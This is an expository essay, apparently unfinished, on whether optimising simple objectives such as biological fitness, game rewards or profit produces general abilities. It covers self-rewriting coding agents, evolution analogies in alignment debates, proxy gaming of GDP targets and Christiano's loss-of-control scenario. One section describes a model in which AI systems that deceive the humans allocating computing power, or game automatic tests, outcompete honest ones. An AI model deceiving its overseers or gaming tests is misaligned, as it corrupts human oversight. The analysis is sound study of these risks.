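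When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though these populations produced more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). With only EQU rewarded, an organism with most of the parts of EQU did no better than one with none. Similarly, when a language model fails every attempt at a problem, the attempts that were nearly right earn no more reward than the rest.

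No particular step was essential for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues also removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in all 36 possible ways, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34 per cent), compared with 46 per cent when every reward was in place. The difference could be due to chance. In one population they examined closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

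Some of the steps were harmful when they occurred. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had that version of the program. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first EQU organism, EQU disappeared. EQU depended on a harmful mutation in this way in three of the 23 successful populations. So a population can get past a drop in the score, at least when the drop is short and an unfit individual survives long enough to have offspring.

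Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good reply for biology, where nobody sets the rewards and the simpler traits must themselves help organisms reproduce. It is less reassuring for an engineer, who would have to find eight suitable intermediate tasks and decide how much to reward each. EQU was also not a by-product, because the researchers rewarded it directly. They showed that an ability can fail to evolve even when it has a large reward of its own.

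### Opponents as a source of steps

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the players created the intermediate steps for each other. The reward stayed the same, but the behaviour needed to earn it changed as the opponents improved. Locking the ramps gained the hiders nothing until the seekers learned to use them to climb into shelters. After that, whether the hiders stayed hidden depended on it. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence of strategies and counter-strategies an *autocurriculum*, because each team's new strategy gives the other something new to learn. The difficulty also stays about right, since both teams start as beginners and improve together.

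The hiders' reward did not reliably reflect this progress. It kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. The sequence also depended on the scale of training. When Baker and colleagues cut the experience used for each network update to a quarter or less, training never converged.

Competition doesn't guarantee a useful next step. Lehman and Stanley list several ways earlier contests between evolving programs had stalled. Some cycled back to old strategies, and some settled into mediocrity. In others, one side got so far ahead that the other could no longer learn from playing it. Baker and colleagues doubt that their game would produce more than its six stages without changes to the arena.

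In transfer tests by Baker and colleagues, hide-and-seek training helped on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in an order that the agent had to discover, and placing boxes on marked spots. On a test of counting boxes that had moved out of sight, the agents did slightly worse than agents trained to seek novelty. Baker and colleagues also tested players from each stage of training. Memory, as measured by the navigation tasks, improved over the stages, but skill at handling objects was unrelated to the stage the players had reached. This is rather surprising, because the later strategies look like increasingly clever uses of boxes and ramps. It suggests that progressing through the stages mainly made the players better at hide-and-seek.

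### Keeping earlier designs

A search can also get past a dip in the score by keeping designs that are not currently the best. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

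Their system starts with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent studies records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version then attempts a set of tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system picks each new parent from the whole archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring but giving every agent some chance of being picked.

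After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The objective counted only solved tasks, but the agents also acquired better tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and began to make several attempts and choose the best. The gains carried over to some extent, as an agent developed on SWE-bench alone scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot. However, most of the agents' programming ability came from the language model, which had learned it beforehand and did not change.

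Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, so that each new agent replaced the last. This version did worse on both benchmarks, because a bad change made later improvements harder. The archive may have helped only by preserving good agents, since the system without one always built on the newest agent, even when an earlier one had been better. A comparison with a system that always built on the best agent so far would help show whether the archive does more than that.

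Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, which is some direct evidence that weaker designs mattered, since a system that kept only the best would have dropped them. But the scores are noisy. For an agent that solves 40 per cent of tasks, the score on a sample of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a small dip could be due to chance.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns past failures into suggestions for improvement, and the agents cannot alter it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agents rewrite this procedure as well, and tried them on two tasks outside programming. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward,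 and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median test scores over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

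The zeros for paper decisions are below the score of about 0.5 that tossing a coin would get. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning the format. The run without an archive again built on the newest agent each time, and the intervals are wide.

The robot task also has a deceptive objective. Standing as tall as possible is an easy way to raise the body. Jumping raises it further, but the robot has to stop standing still to learn this. The full system nearly always wrote rewards that led to jumping. Its median score was slightly higher than the 0.348 from a standard reward that directly optimised the test measure.

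*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems of this kind as "fully open-ended", but Zhang and colleagues say that the results from their own system do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Their tasks, tests and underlying language model all stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

### How much the set-up contributes

The digital organisms show most clearly how much a simple objective can leave out. EQU earned the same reward in every version of the experiment, yet the number of populations that evolved it fell from 23 in 50 to none when the experimenters removed eight other rewards. In the other cases too, the designers supplied more than a score. Novelty search needed the outer walls of the maze, the hiders needed seekers who were also learning, and the coding agents needed a language model that could already program.

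Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful learner with one reward in a rich enough environment would acquire the abilities of intelligence. This demands more of the environment than it first appears, because the environment has to reward enough of the partial versions of an ability as well as the finished one. A squirrel's world may well do both. A squirrel that can remember where it buried one nut gets a meal, long before it can plan for the winter. If it were rewarded only for surviving until spring, remembering one nut would bring no reward.

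## Biological fitness

Natural selection favours heritable traits that raise *fitness*, an organism's expected number of surviving offspring. This definition doesn't include any specific ability, yet selection has produced crows that use tools and people who prove theorems.

### How selection changes a population

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this version:

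change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + Σ *s*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the trait's value in organisms of type *i*, *f* is fitness and *f̄* is the population's average fitness. *s*ᵢ is the share of all offspring that type *i* produces, and *z*ᵢ′ is the trait's average value among those offspring. The first term measures selection and is positive when organisms with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents.

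Suppose half the animals in a population see well at dusk and average 1.1 surviving offspring each, while the other half average 1.0. Let *z* be 1 for animals with the trait and 0 for the rest, and suppose offspring always have the same *z* as their parent. Average fitness is 1.05, so the first term is 0.5 × 1.1/1.05 − 0.5, or about 0.024, and the second is zero. The share of animals with the trait therefore rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation. If the advantage stays the same, it reaches 72 per cent after ten generations and 99 per cent after fifty.

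How reliably a trait is inherited matters as much as the advantage it gives. If 5 per cent of the offspring of sharp-sighted parents did not inherit the trait, its share would fall slightly, to 49.8 per cent.

The equation has no term for what a trait is for. Good night vision spreads because it goes along with having more offspring, and a useless trait that happened to go along with good night vision would spread too. If 60 per cent of the animals with good night vision had a white tail, compared with 40 per cent of the others, the share of animals with white tails would rise from 50 to 50.5 per cent, even though the tails had no benefit.

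If the trait *z* is fitness itself and there is no mutation, the equation implies that average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. This is a form of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.05 to about 1.052. Variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall if each type's fitness stays fixed and there is no mutation. Most mutations that affect fitness lower it.

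With enough mutation, selection may not favour the fittest design. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth rate of a population whose fitness falls away on all sides of a peak. For example, two populations might each occupy such a peak in a two-dimensional space of designs. The first peak has a fitness of 2 but is only as wide as a typical mutation. The second has a fitness of only 1.2 but is ten times as wide as a typical mutation. By the formula, the first population changes by a factor of 0.76 per generation and the second by 1.09, so the first dies out. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

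### Adaptations, side effects and reuse

An *adaptation* is a heritable trait that spread because it increased reproductive success in past environments, according to Georgia Tech's *Summary of Gould & Lewontin (1979)*. Eyes are an example. But organisms also have features that selection never favoured for their own sake, such as the white tails.

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, made this point with an example from architecture. A dome that rests on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces, or spandrels, where the arches meet. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the arches and dome made these spaces unavoidable, and artists then decorated them with mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them. Biologists now use *spandrel* for a trait that arose as a side effect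 of something else.

Gould and Lewontin criticised the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each. They gave more weight to the ways an organism's development and ancestry limit what it can become. Gould later stressed, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, that their paper attacked the idea that selection accounts for everything in an organism's form, not natural selection itself, "which obviously happens".

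In 1982, Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term *exaptation* for a trait that now helps its owner in a way it was not originally selected for. Feathers are a standard example, since they probably kept animals warm before they helped any fly. A spandrel that later becomes useful is also an exaptation. "Spandrel" describes how a trait began, while "exaptation" describes how its present use differs from its origin.

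Human mathematics doesn't fit into a single category. A rough sense of number, which many animals share, may well be an adaptation, since it helps an animal choose the bush with more berries. Algebra is only a few thousand years old, and being able to solve equations did not give our ancestors more children. The ability to learn it seems to be a side effect of abilities such as language, memory and planning, which probably spread because they were useful for other things. Using those abilities for mathematics counts as exaptation in Gould and Vrba's strict sense only if mathematics helps people to have surviving children, which is far from clear.

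Mathematics largely fits the standards for a by-product ability, since the definition of fitness does not include it and no designer arranged the ancestral environment to teach it. However, people deliberately teach mathematics to their children, and hardly anyone reinvents calculus alone. Selection produced a brain that could learn mathematics as a by-product, and human culture supplied most of the mathematics.

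### Evolution as proof of what is possible

Human evolution shows that a process can produce general intelligence without aiming at it. Some writers also argue that if blind evolution could produce it, clever engineers should be able to do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), point out that this argument doesn't account for an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers.

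Suppose intelligent life evolves on one Earth-like planet in ten, or on only one in a billion billion, in a universe with enough planets for it to happen somewhere. In either case, everyone who wonders how likely this was lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. They therefore cannot tell which case they are in just from the fact that it evolved on their planet.

This objection affects the claim that a similar process is likely to produce intelligence again, but not the claim that selection *can* produce it, which one success is enough to prove. The objection is also open to dispute, because theorists disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. On some views, one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, and therefore for those on which intelligence evolves more easily.

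Evidence from other clever animals is less exposed to the bias. Humans needed intelligent ancestors to ask the question, but they could have asked it even if octopuses had never become clever. The last common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans was probably something like a flatworm, so a good deal of their cleverness must have evolved separately. If getting from a flatworm to an octopus had required extraordinary luck, humans would probably not share a planet with octopuses.

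That makes octopus-level or crow-level intelligence look fairly easy to evolve from such an ancestor, but it leaves at least two gaps. The step from a crow's intelligence to a human's might still be very unlikely, since it has happened only once. The ancestor's nervous system might also have been a lucky starting point. If it was unusually easy to extend, all its descendants would have inherited that advantage. Intelligence evolving repeatedly among them would then be weaker evidence than if it had evolved in unrelated lineages, because it would not show how often a suitable nervous system arises.

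Repeating evolution on computers would also take a lot of computing power. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, credits Shulman and Bostrom with the estimate that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to match the computation involved in the whole evolution of intelligence. Engineers might need far less computing power, because they can skip most of what evolution tried. But they would then be providing some of the help that a simple criterion was supposed to make unnecessary. Lenski's digital organisms never evolved a hard function without rewards for easier ones, which suggests that such help can matter a great deal.

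### Selected for fitness, pursuing other things

People seldom use their intelligence to maximise their number of descendants. For example, they use contraception to have sex without having children. Some writers on AI safety take this as a warning that training an AI system on one objective will not make it pursue that objective.

The usual version of the argument concerns *inclusive fitness*, which counts both an organism's own offspring and the help it gives to relatives who share its genes. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment both tended to spread their genes. Humans can now work out which actions would spread their genes most, but they still do not choose food or partners on that basis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, concludes that even very thorough training on an exact and simple objective does not make a system pursue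 that objective once its circumstances change.

Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, objects that fitness was never a fixed target. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. All 36 light moths breed, along with three-quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 egg or sperm cells, each copy of the "light" gene leaves an average of 45 copies and each copy of the "dark" gene leaves 32.5. These averages are the genes' fitnesses. The breeder was trying to get light moths, and the fitnesses only measure how strongly the breeding favoured those moths.

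Sotala thinks the same is true in nature, where the favoured trait keeps changing. Pale peppered moths were once common in England because they were hard for birds to see. When soot blackened the cities, dark moths became more common, and when the air got cleaner, pale ones returned. In some bacteria, the favoured trait changes in a cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills its rivals, after which making the toxin wastes energy. Strains that make only the antidote then take over, followed by strains that make neither, which leaves the population vulnerable to the toxin again.

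Sotala also denies that contraception marks a break with the past. Human parents have always limited their families, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers do, because children are a burden when foraging but can work on a farm. Sotala argues that evolution gave people desires for sex, children and other things, and that people still weigh these desires much as they always did. In a 2022 survey that he cites, 78 per cent of people had children or wanted them. If he is right, an AI system that its developers train consistently towards one goal might keep to it even better than humans have kept to their evolved desires.

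In the comments under Sotala's essay, a user called leogao raises two strong objections. The first is that the moths' colours were not arbitrary. Dark or pale moths spread when their colour helped them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe the target better than either colour does. This differs from a breeder choosing a colour first and then arranging which moths breed, even though the arithmetic is the same. The second objection is that an AI system can also face changing demands under a fixed objective, since a tactic that beats weak opponents at Go may fail against stronger ones.

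On this view, old desires can have new results without anything new appearing in the mind. Curiosity, compassion and the fear of death are very old, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. These desires are general and do not specify particular actions, so people work out new actions when the world changes. leogao gives abstract mathematics as another example, because selection could never have favoured it directly.

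The other objection is that hardly any men donate to sperm banks, even though a man who donated often could have hundreds of children with very little effort, and most men could easily find this out. The same commenter rejects the comparison between infanticide and contraception because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy, so killing a newborn spares the mother far less than not conceiving it.

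Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks when human desires evolved, so selection never favoured using them. This explanation is surely right, but it concedes most of his critics' point, which is that selection leaves behind desires that promoted fitness in the old environment, not a desire for fitness itself. He accepts a weak form of the argument, that what a process produces need not keep serving the process's purpose once the context changes. He rejects the stronger claim that the result is likely to become unrecognisable. leogao considers the weak form enough to cause concern. The evidence from humans supports the weak form well, but is of little use for predicting how large the change would be in a different kind of system.

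### Whether human numbers count as success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges human intelligence by its outcome rather than by people's motives. He estimates that there are more than 10,000 times as many humans as one would expect of a typical great ape, which makes human intelligence a great success by evolution's standard. A failure would have been a species that became too clever to bother reproducing and died out, but archaeologists have found no ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. Cannell acknowledges a selection effect, since people could not have descended from a species that failed in this way, but he thinks they might have found traces of others.

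His critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than large populations. The Price equation supports them on this, because it tracks averages and shares, not population size.

The two standards can conflict. One commenter describes a gene that gives its carriers a small advantage, though each copy slightly harms the whole species. Suppose carriers have a fitness of 1.1 − 0.3*p* and non-carriers have 1.0 − 0.3*p*, where *p* is the proportion of carriers. Carriers are always fitter, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. Everyone's fitness is then 0.8, and the population shrinks by a fifth each generation. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear even though it helped the species.

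Cannell responds that selection also acts on groups and species, and that a gene which destroys its hosts eventually destroys itself. His critics think this force is much weaker than competition between genes within a species. They also object to picking an impressive outcome after the fact and claiming that selection was optimising for it all along. They seem to be right on this second point, since a large population shows only that human desires have not been disastrous for reproduction so far, which is a much lower standard than pursuing fitness.

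Birth rates in many rich countries are now too low to keep their populations stable. Another commenter predicts that selection will correct this, because people who want more children leave more descendants who share that wish. That may happen, but culture can change people's behaviour much faster than selection can change their genes.

### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that none of this is much use for predicting AI. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly increase and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards, which resembles a sharp left turn, but Pope thinks the cause does not apply to AI.

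Natural selection slowly changes genes, and the genes build a brain that learns quickly during one lifetime. At a conservative estimate of two updates per second, a brain updates about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection updates the genes once. In most animals, nearly everything the brain learns is lost at death. Human knowledge began to accumulate once people could pass it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

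AI developers don't normally train this way. They adjust the parameters of one large model directly, rather than running billions of learning steps inside a system and then discarding the results. So there is no vast store of wasted learning for an AI system to unlock suddenly. Pope expects progress to speed up if AI systems start to do AI research or collect their own training data, but by far less.

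Pope makes a similar point about contraception. Modern people learned their habits and values in the modern environment, not the ancestral one, so he compares ancestral and modern humans to separate training runs of the same learner on different data. Critics of AI often compare them instead to a single system during training and after its release. Two separate runs can end differently without either system having changed its behaviour in a new situation.

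This is a good objection to treating human history as a direct forecast, but it does not show that AI training avoids the problem. A trained system can still meet situations unlike those it learned from, and researchers can test what it pursues there without relying on the comparison with evolution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the dispute in 2025, agrees that human evolution is not a great analogy for training advanced AI, but thinks a modified, fictional version of the story is useful. He puts a lot of weight on whether future systems will learn autonomously, as people do when they develop new ideas.

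If culture caused the great leap, as in Pope's account, selection for fitness produced powerful learners, who then developed modern science and engineering by drawing on a lifetime of experience and a growing stock of other people's discoveries. The example still supports the claim that a simple criterion can lead to advanced abilities, but it did so much less directly than one would expect from the criterion alone.

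### AI systems that design their successors

AI development resembles evolution more closely if AI systems design other AI systems and compete for computing power. Harris models this as a branching tree in which each program suggests successors with certain probabilities. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people allocate to its line. Unlike genetic mutations, changes between generations can be large and deliberate, and a line never returns to an earlier design.

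Fitness need not increase in this model. A program might produce one successor slightly worse than itself, which does the same, and so on forever. Long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants do, which Harris measures by averaging growth over many generations, using a geometric mean because growth multiplies. For example, a line whose average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has no net growth over two generations, so a line that stays at 1.1 eventually overtakes it.

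Harris adds two assumptions to guarantee improvement. Fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all exact copies with the same fitness. Locked copies preserve good designs while other lines keep changing. He proves that the population's average fitness then approaches the highest level any line can reach.

That result is good only if fitness measures the right thing. Suppose people allocate computing power according to how useful a system seems, and its fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving them. Harris assumes that the two evolve independently, so a deceptive system is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Fitness is then highest when both capability and deception are at their maximum. If capability can add up to 10 and deception up to 3,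 the highest possible fitness is 13, while a fully capable but honest design scores 10. Starting from equal numbers, locked copies of the 13-point design would outnumber locked copies of the honest one by about 14 to 1 after ten generations.

Harris suggests that automatic tests could reduce the pressure to deceive human judges, because the judges would have no say in the result. Systems could still raise their test scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the test. Relying on averages is also dangerous, because if a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome can be catastrophic even when almost every program is close to the maximum fitness.

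The model is entirely theoretical. It leaves out communication and strategy among AI systems, and its programs cannot learn from how people respond to them or combine designs from separate lines. The assumption that deception always adds to fitness is especially important, because if people caught deceptive systems often enough and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception. But the same selection would favour any system that deceived people without getting caught.

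## Profit and economic output

A firm that keeps losing money eventually has to close. Profit doesn't specify any product or method, so it can act as a general objective, much as fitness does. Firms seeking profit have developed assembly lines, container shipping and microchips.

### Survival of the profitable

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists could explain a great deal about firms without assuming that managers know how to maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, each decision has a range of possible outcomes, and the option with the higher average profit may also carry a higher risk of ruin, so a manager can't choose between options just by aiming to maximise profit. A firm only needs a positive profit to survive, and to make one it has to do better than its actual competitors, which may not be very good.

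Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might call their drivers wise. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course.

Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by chance, and nobody can judge whether it did without knowing how many firms started.

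Alchian compares positive profit to natural selection, imitation to heredity and innovation to mutation. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up on prices. Some copy badly and so innovate by accident, and others copy the mistake if it is profitable. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, even if no manager decided to.

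Methods can spread in this way without anyone choosing them for society. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had not explained how firms keep a successful method and pass it on. If a firm did well by luck, its rivals may have nothing to copy. Winter also thought selection would be weak where competition was weak.

Even strong competition selects for survival, which is not quite the same as profit. A firm that pays its earnings out to its owners has less cash for bad years than one that keeps them. In models where investors finance a wide enough variety of new firms, most of the firms that last a long time do not maximise profit.

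The best examples of by-products are technologies that turned out to be useful for something other than their original purpose. Chip firms developed graphics processors largely to draw video games, and researchers later found that the same chips were very good at training neural networks. This resembles exaptation in biology, in which a trait that evolved for one function comes to serve another. Most innovations are less clear examples of by-products, because somebody in the firm was trying to produce them.

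### Plans, prices and laws

Alchian did not deny that people plan, and planning is the biggest difference between a market and natural selection. An engineer can reject a bad bridge design before anyone builds it, whereas natural selection acts only on traits that organisms already have. Planning also lets people accept losses for the sake of later profits. Alchian compares a firm that improves by small steps to a short-sighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks, which can reach the top of one rock but may have to climb down to reach the top of the pile. Amazon, founded in 1994, made no annual profit until 2003. Investors kept it going because they expected profits later, but an optimiser that judged firms by each year's result would have removed it.

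Prices and laws determine which methods are profitable. A factory that can dump waste in a river for free has lower costs than one that treats it, and a tax on dumping can reverse that. Voters and governments can therefore change the objective that firms face, which nobody can do for natural selection in the wild.

No firm maximises gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces. Statisticians calculate that total afterwards. Suppose a bakery spends £40 on ingredients and £45 on wages, and sells its bread for £100. Its profit is £15, and it adds £60 to GDP. If it cuts wages by £5 and still sells the same bread for £100, its profit rises to £20 but its contribution to GDP stays at £60. Many other ways of raising profit do raise output.

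Silver and colleagues argued that maximising one reward could produce intelligence. In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, argues that they repeated an old mistake from economics. He traces their hypothesis to *Homo economicus*, or economic man, the imaginary person who calculates how best to increase his wealth, and describes two groups of people who don't fit this model. A typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward, since society captures most of the benefit, and many criminals would earn more over a lifetime from legal work. One could add "fulfilment" to the innovator's reward, but then an observer can no longer say what the innovator is maximising.

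This seems right as a description of people, but it weakens the claim that optimising profit can produce abilities less, because Alchian's argument doesn't assume that people behave like economic man. If a thousand inventors overestimate their chances and three succeed, other firms can copy those three, even if it was a bad bet for the rest.

Glukhov has a better argument about learning. To estimate by trial and error the reward for founding a company, a person would have to found many companies, and few people live long enough to do that. Instead, people rely on habits, norms and rules of thumb. Glukhov also points to economic models in which "zero-intelligence" traders, programs with almost no ability to reason, produce realistic market behaviour, and he concludes that the rules of the market produce the complexity. This supports the objection that the environment contributes more than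 the reward does.

### GDP as a proxy for welfare

Governments try to raise GDP, partly because they see it as a sign of how well people live. In *Beyond GDP?*, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016) tested how well GDP reflects this. Their welfare index combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in a given country, without knowing whether he will be rich or poor or when he will die. The country's index is the fraction of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States as attractive to him as a random life in that country.

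In their main version, satisfaction depends on the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount. That is why inequality matters. An even chance of consuming $20,000 or $80,000 a year is worth the same as a certain $40,000, although the average is $50,000. France shows how the pieces add up:

| 2005 figures | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 67 | 100 |
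| Consumption per person (US = 100) | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 80 | about 77 |
| Hours worked per person in a year | 535 | 877 |
| Inequality (standard deviation of log consumption) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Welfare index (US = 100) | 92 | 100 |

Longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each add roughly 10 points to the French figure. For most developing countries, these adjustments lower the figure. In those that Jones and Klenow examined, shorter lives alone reduce welfare by 15 to 50 per cent.

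Across countries, the correlation between the index and GDP per person is 0.98, yet in the 13 countries with detailed household data the median gap between the two is about 35 per cent. The correlation is high despite these gaps because incomes differ so much between countries. If one country is twenty times as rich as another, an error of a third hardly affects their order, but the same error can easily change the order of two rich countries or make a policy look good when it isn't. The index itself leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, and it applies one set of preferences to everybody.

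The development economist Lant Pritchett has long argued that growth brings most other good things with it. In 1996 he and Lawrence Summers estimated that a 10 per cent rise in a developing country's income lowers infant mortality by 2 to 4 per cent in the long run. In later work he found that almost all countries with high GDP per person provide the basics of life, such as food, schooling and clean water, and that very poor countries do not.

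In 2009, a French government commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended shifting attention from production to people's well-being, and looking at household income and consumption, how they are distributed and whether they can last. GDP can rise without making people better off, as when a traffic jam causes drivers to burn more petrol.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Pritchett mostly compares poor countries with rich ones, and GDP works very well as a proxy for that comparison. The commission's criticisms matter most to a country that is already rich, or to a government choosing between policies that would raise GDP in different ways. Jones and Klenow point out that long working hours and heavy investment both raise GDP per person but reduce leisure and present consumption, losses that GDP does not record.

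### When growth becomes a target

A correlation of 0.98 across countries as they are need not hold once officials' careers depend on the output figure. In China, the central government controls the careers of provincial leaders. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou reported in a 2005 paper that, between 1979 and 1995, leaders of faster-growing provinces were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. This fits a system that rewards growth, but it does not prove that growth caused the promotions, since well-connected leaders might attract both investment and promotion.

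Local governments also collect the statistics. In 2019 Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song compared the official figures with tax records and other data that local officials would find harder to alter. China's national statistics office had been correcting local reports by about 5 per cent of GDP since the mid-2000s. The economists concluded that local exaggeration grew after 2008 and the corrections did not keep up, so even the official national figures overstated growth. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that officials there had inflated fiscal data for several years.

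China's economy did grow enormously over these decades. The incentive may well have led officials to build roads, attract factories and falsify the results at the same time. People who saw only the reported figure could not tell how much of an increase came from each.

### Paying for one task out of two

A target can do harm even when officials don't lie, because they can neglect whatever it leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991 with a model of a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure.

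Suppose a mechanic can spend time repairing cars or training apprentices. The garage can count repairs but can't measure training well. Each task is worth 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours are the most valuable. On a fixed wage, the mechanic is content to work six hours and doesn't mind how to divide them. The garage asks for three hours of each, which are worth 10√3 + 10√3, or about 34.6.

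Now the garage pays a bonus for each repair. The mechanic works nine hours, all on repairs, because an hour of training takes just as much effort and earns nothing. The work is worth 10√9 + 10√0, or 30. The garage gets 50% more hours but less value, even before it pays the bonus. If it could also measure training and paid equally for both, nine hours split evenly would be worth about 42.4.

The bonus is harmful here because the two tasks compete for the mechanic's time. If apprentices learned by watching repairs, paying for repairs would also produce some training. The result also depends on the mechanic being willing to do some work for a fixed wage. If mechanics would do nothing without a bonus, rewarding one task may be better than rewarding neither. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage is sometimes the best contract, which helps explain why many employers do not pay by results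 even when they can measure some of them. An employer can also separate the tasks, paying one worker per repair and another a salary to teach.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, fears that AI will cause a similar problem across society. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure, but will help them less with goals they can't measure. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded.

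Christiano applies this to firms, police forces and governments. Reported crimes are easier to reduce than actual crimes, and reported satisfaction is easier to raise than quality of life. Optimising such proxies improves things for a while, as the pursuit of profit mostly has. He expects firms to profit increasingly from manipulating customers and influencing regulators as optimisation gets stronger. People would try to correct this, but they would judge their corrections by other proxies.

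One objection is that institutions have always pursued imperfect measures, and people have often repaired the worst results. For example, YouTube's recommendation system first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to account for what viewers said they liked. In the comments on the essay, Christiano accepts that the decline could be brief in calendar time and thinks people will most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replies that anything between success and complete failure would be unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to make better AI and undo such manipulation, while people who could no longer undo it would then lose nearly all control.

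Christiano's argument is persuasive about the direction of the pressure but gives no way to estimate its strength. It also depends on AI being worse at goals that are hard to measure. If training on measurable tasks also produced a general understanding of what people want, that disadvantage would be smaller, although someone would still have to put that understanding to use.

### Economic value as a yardstick for AI

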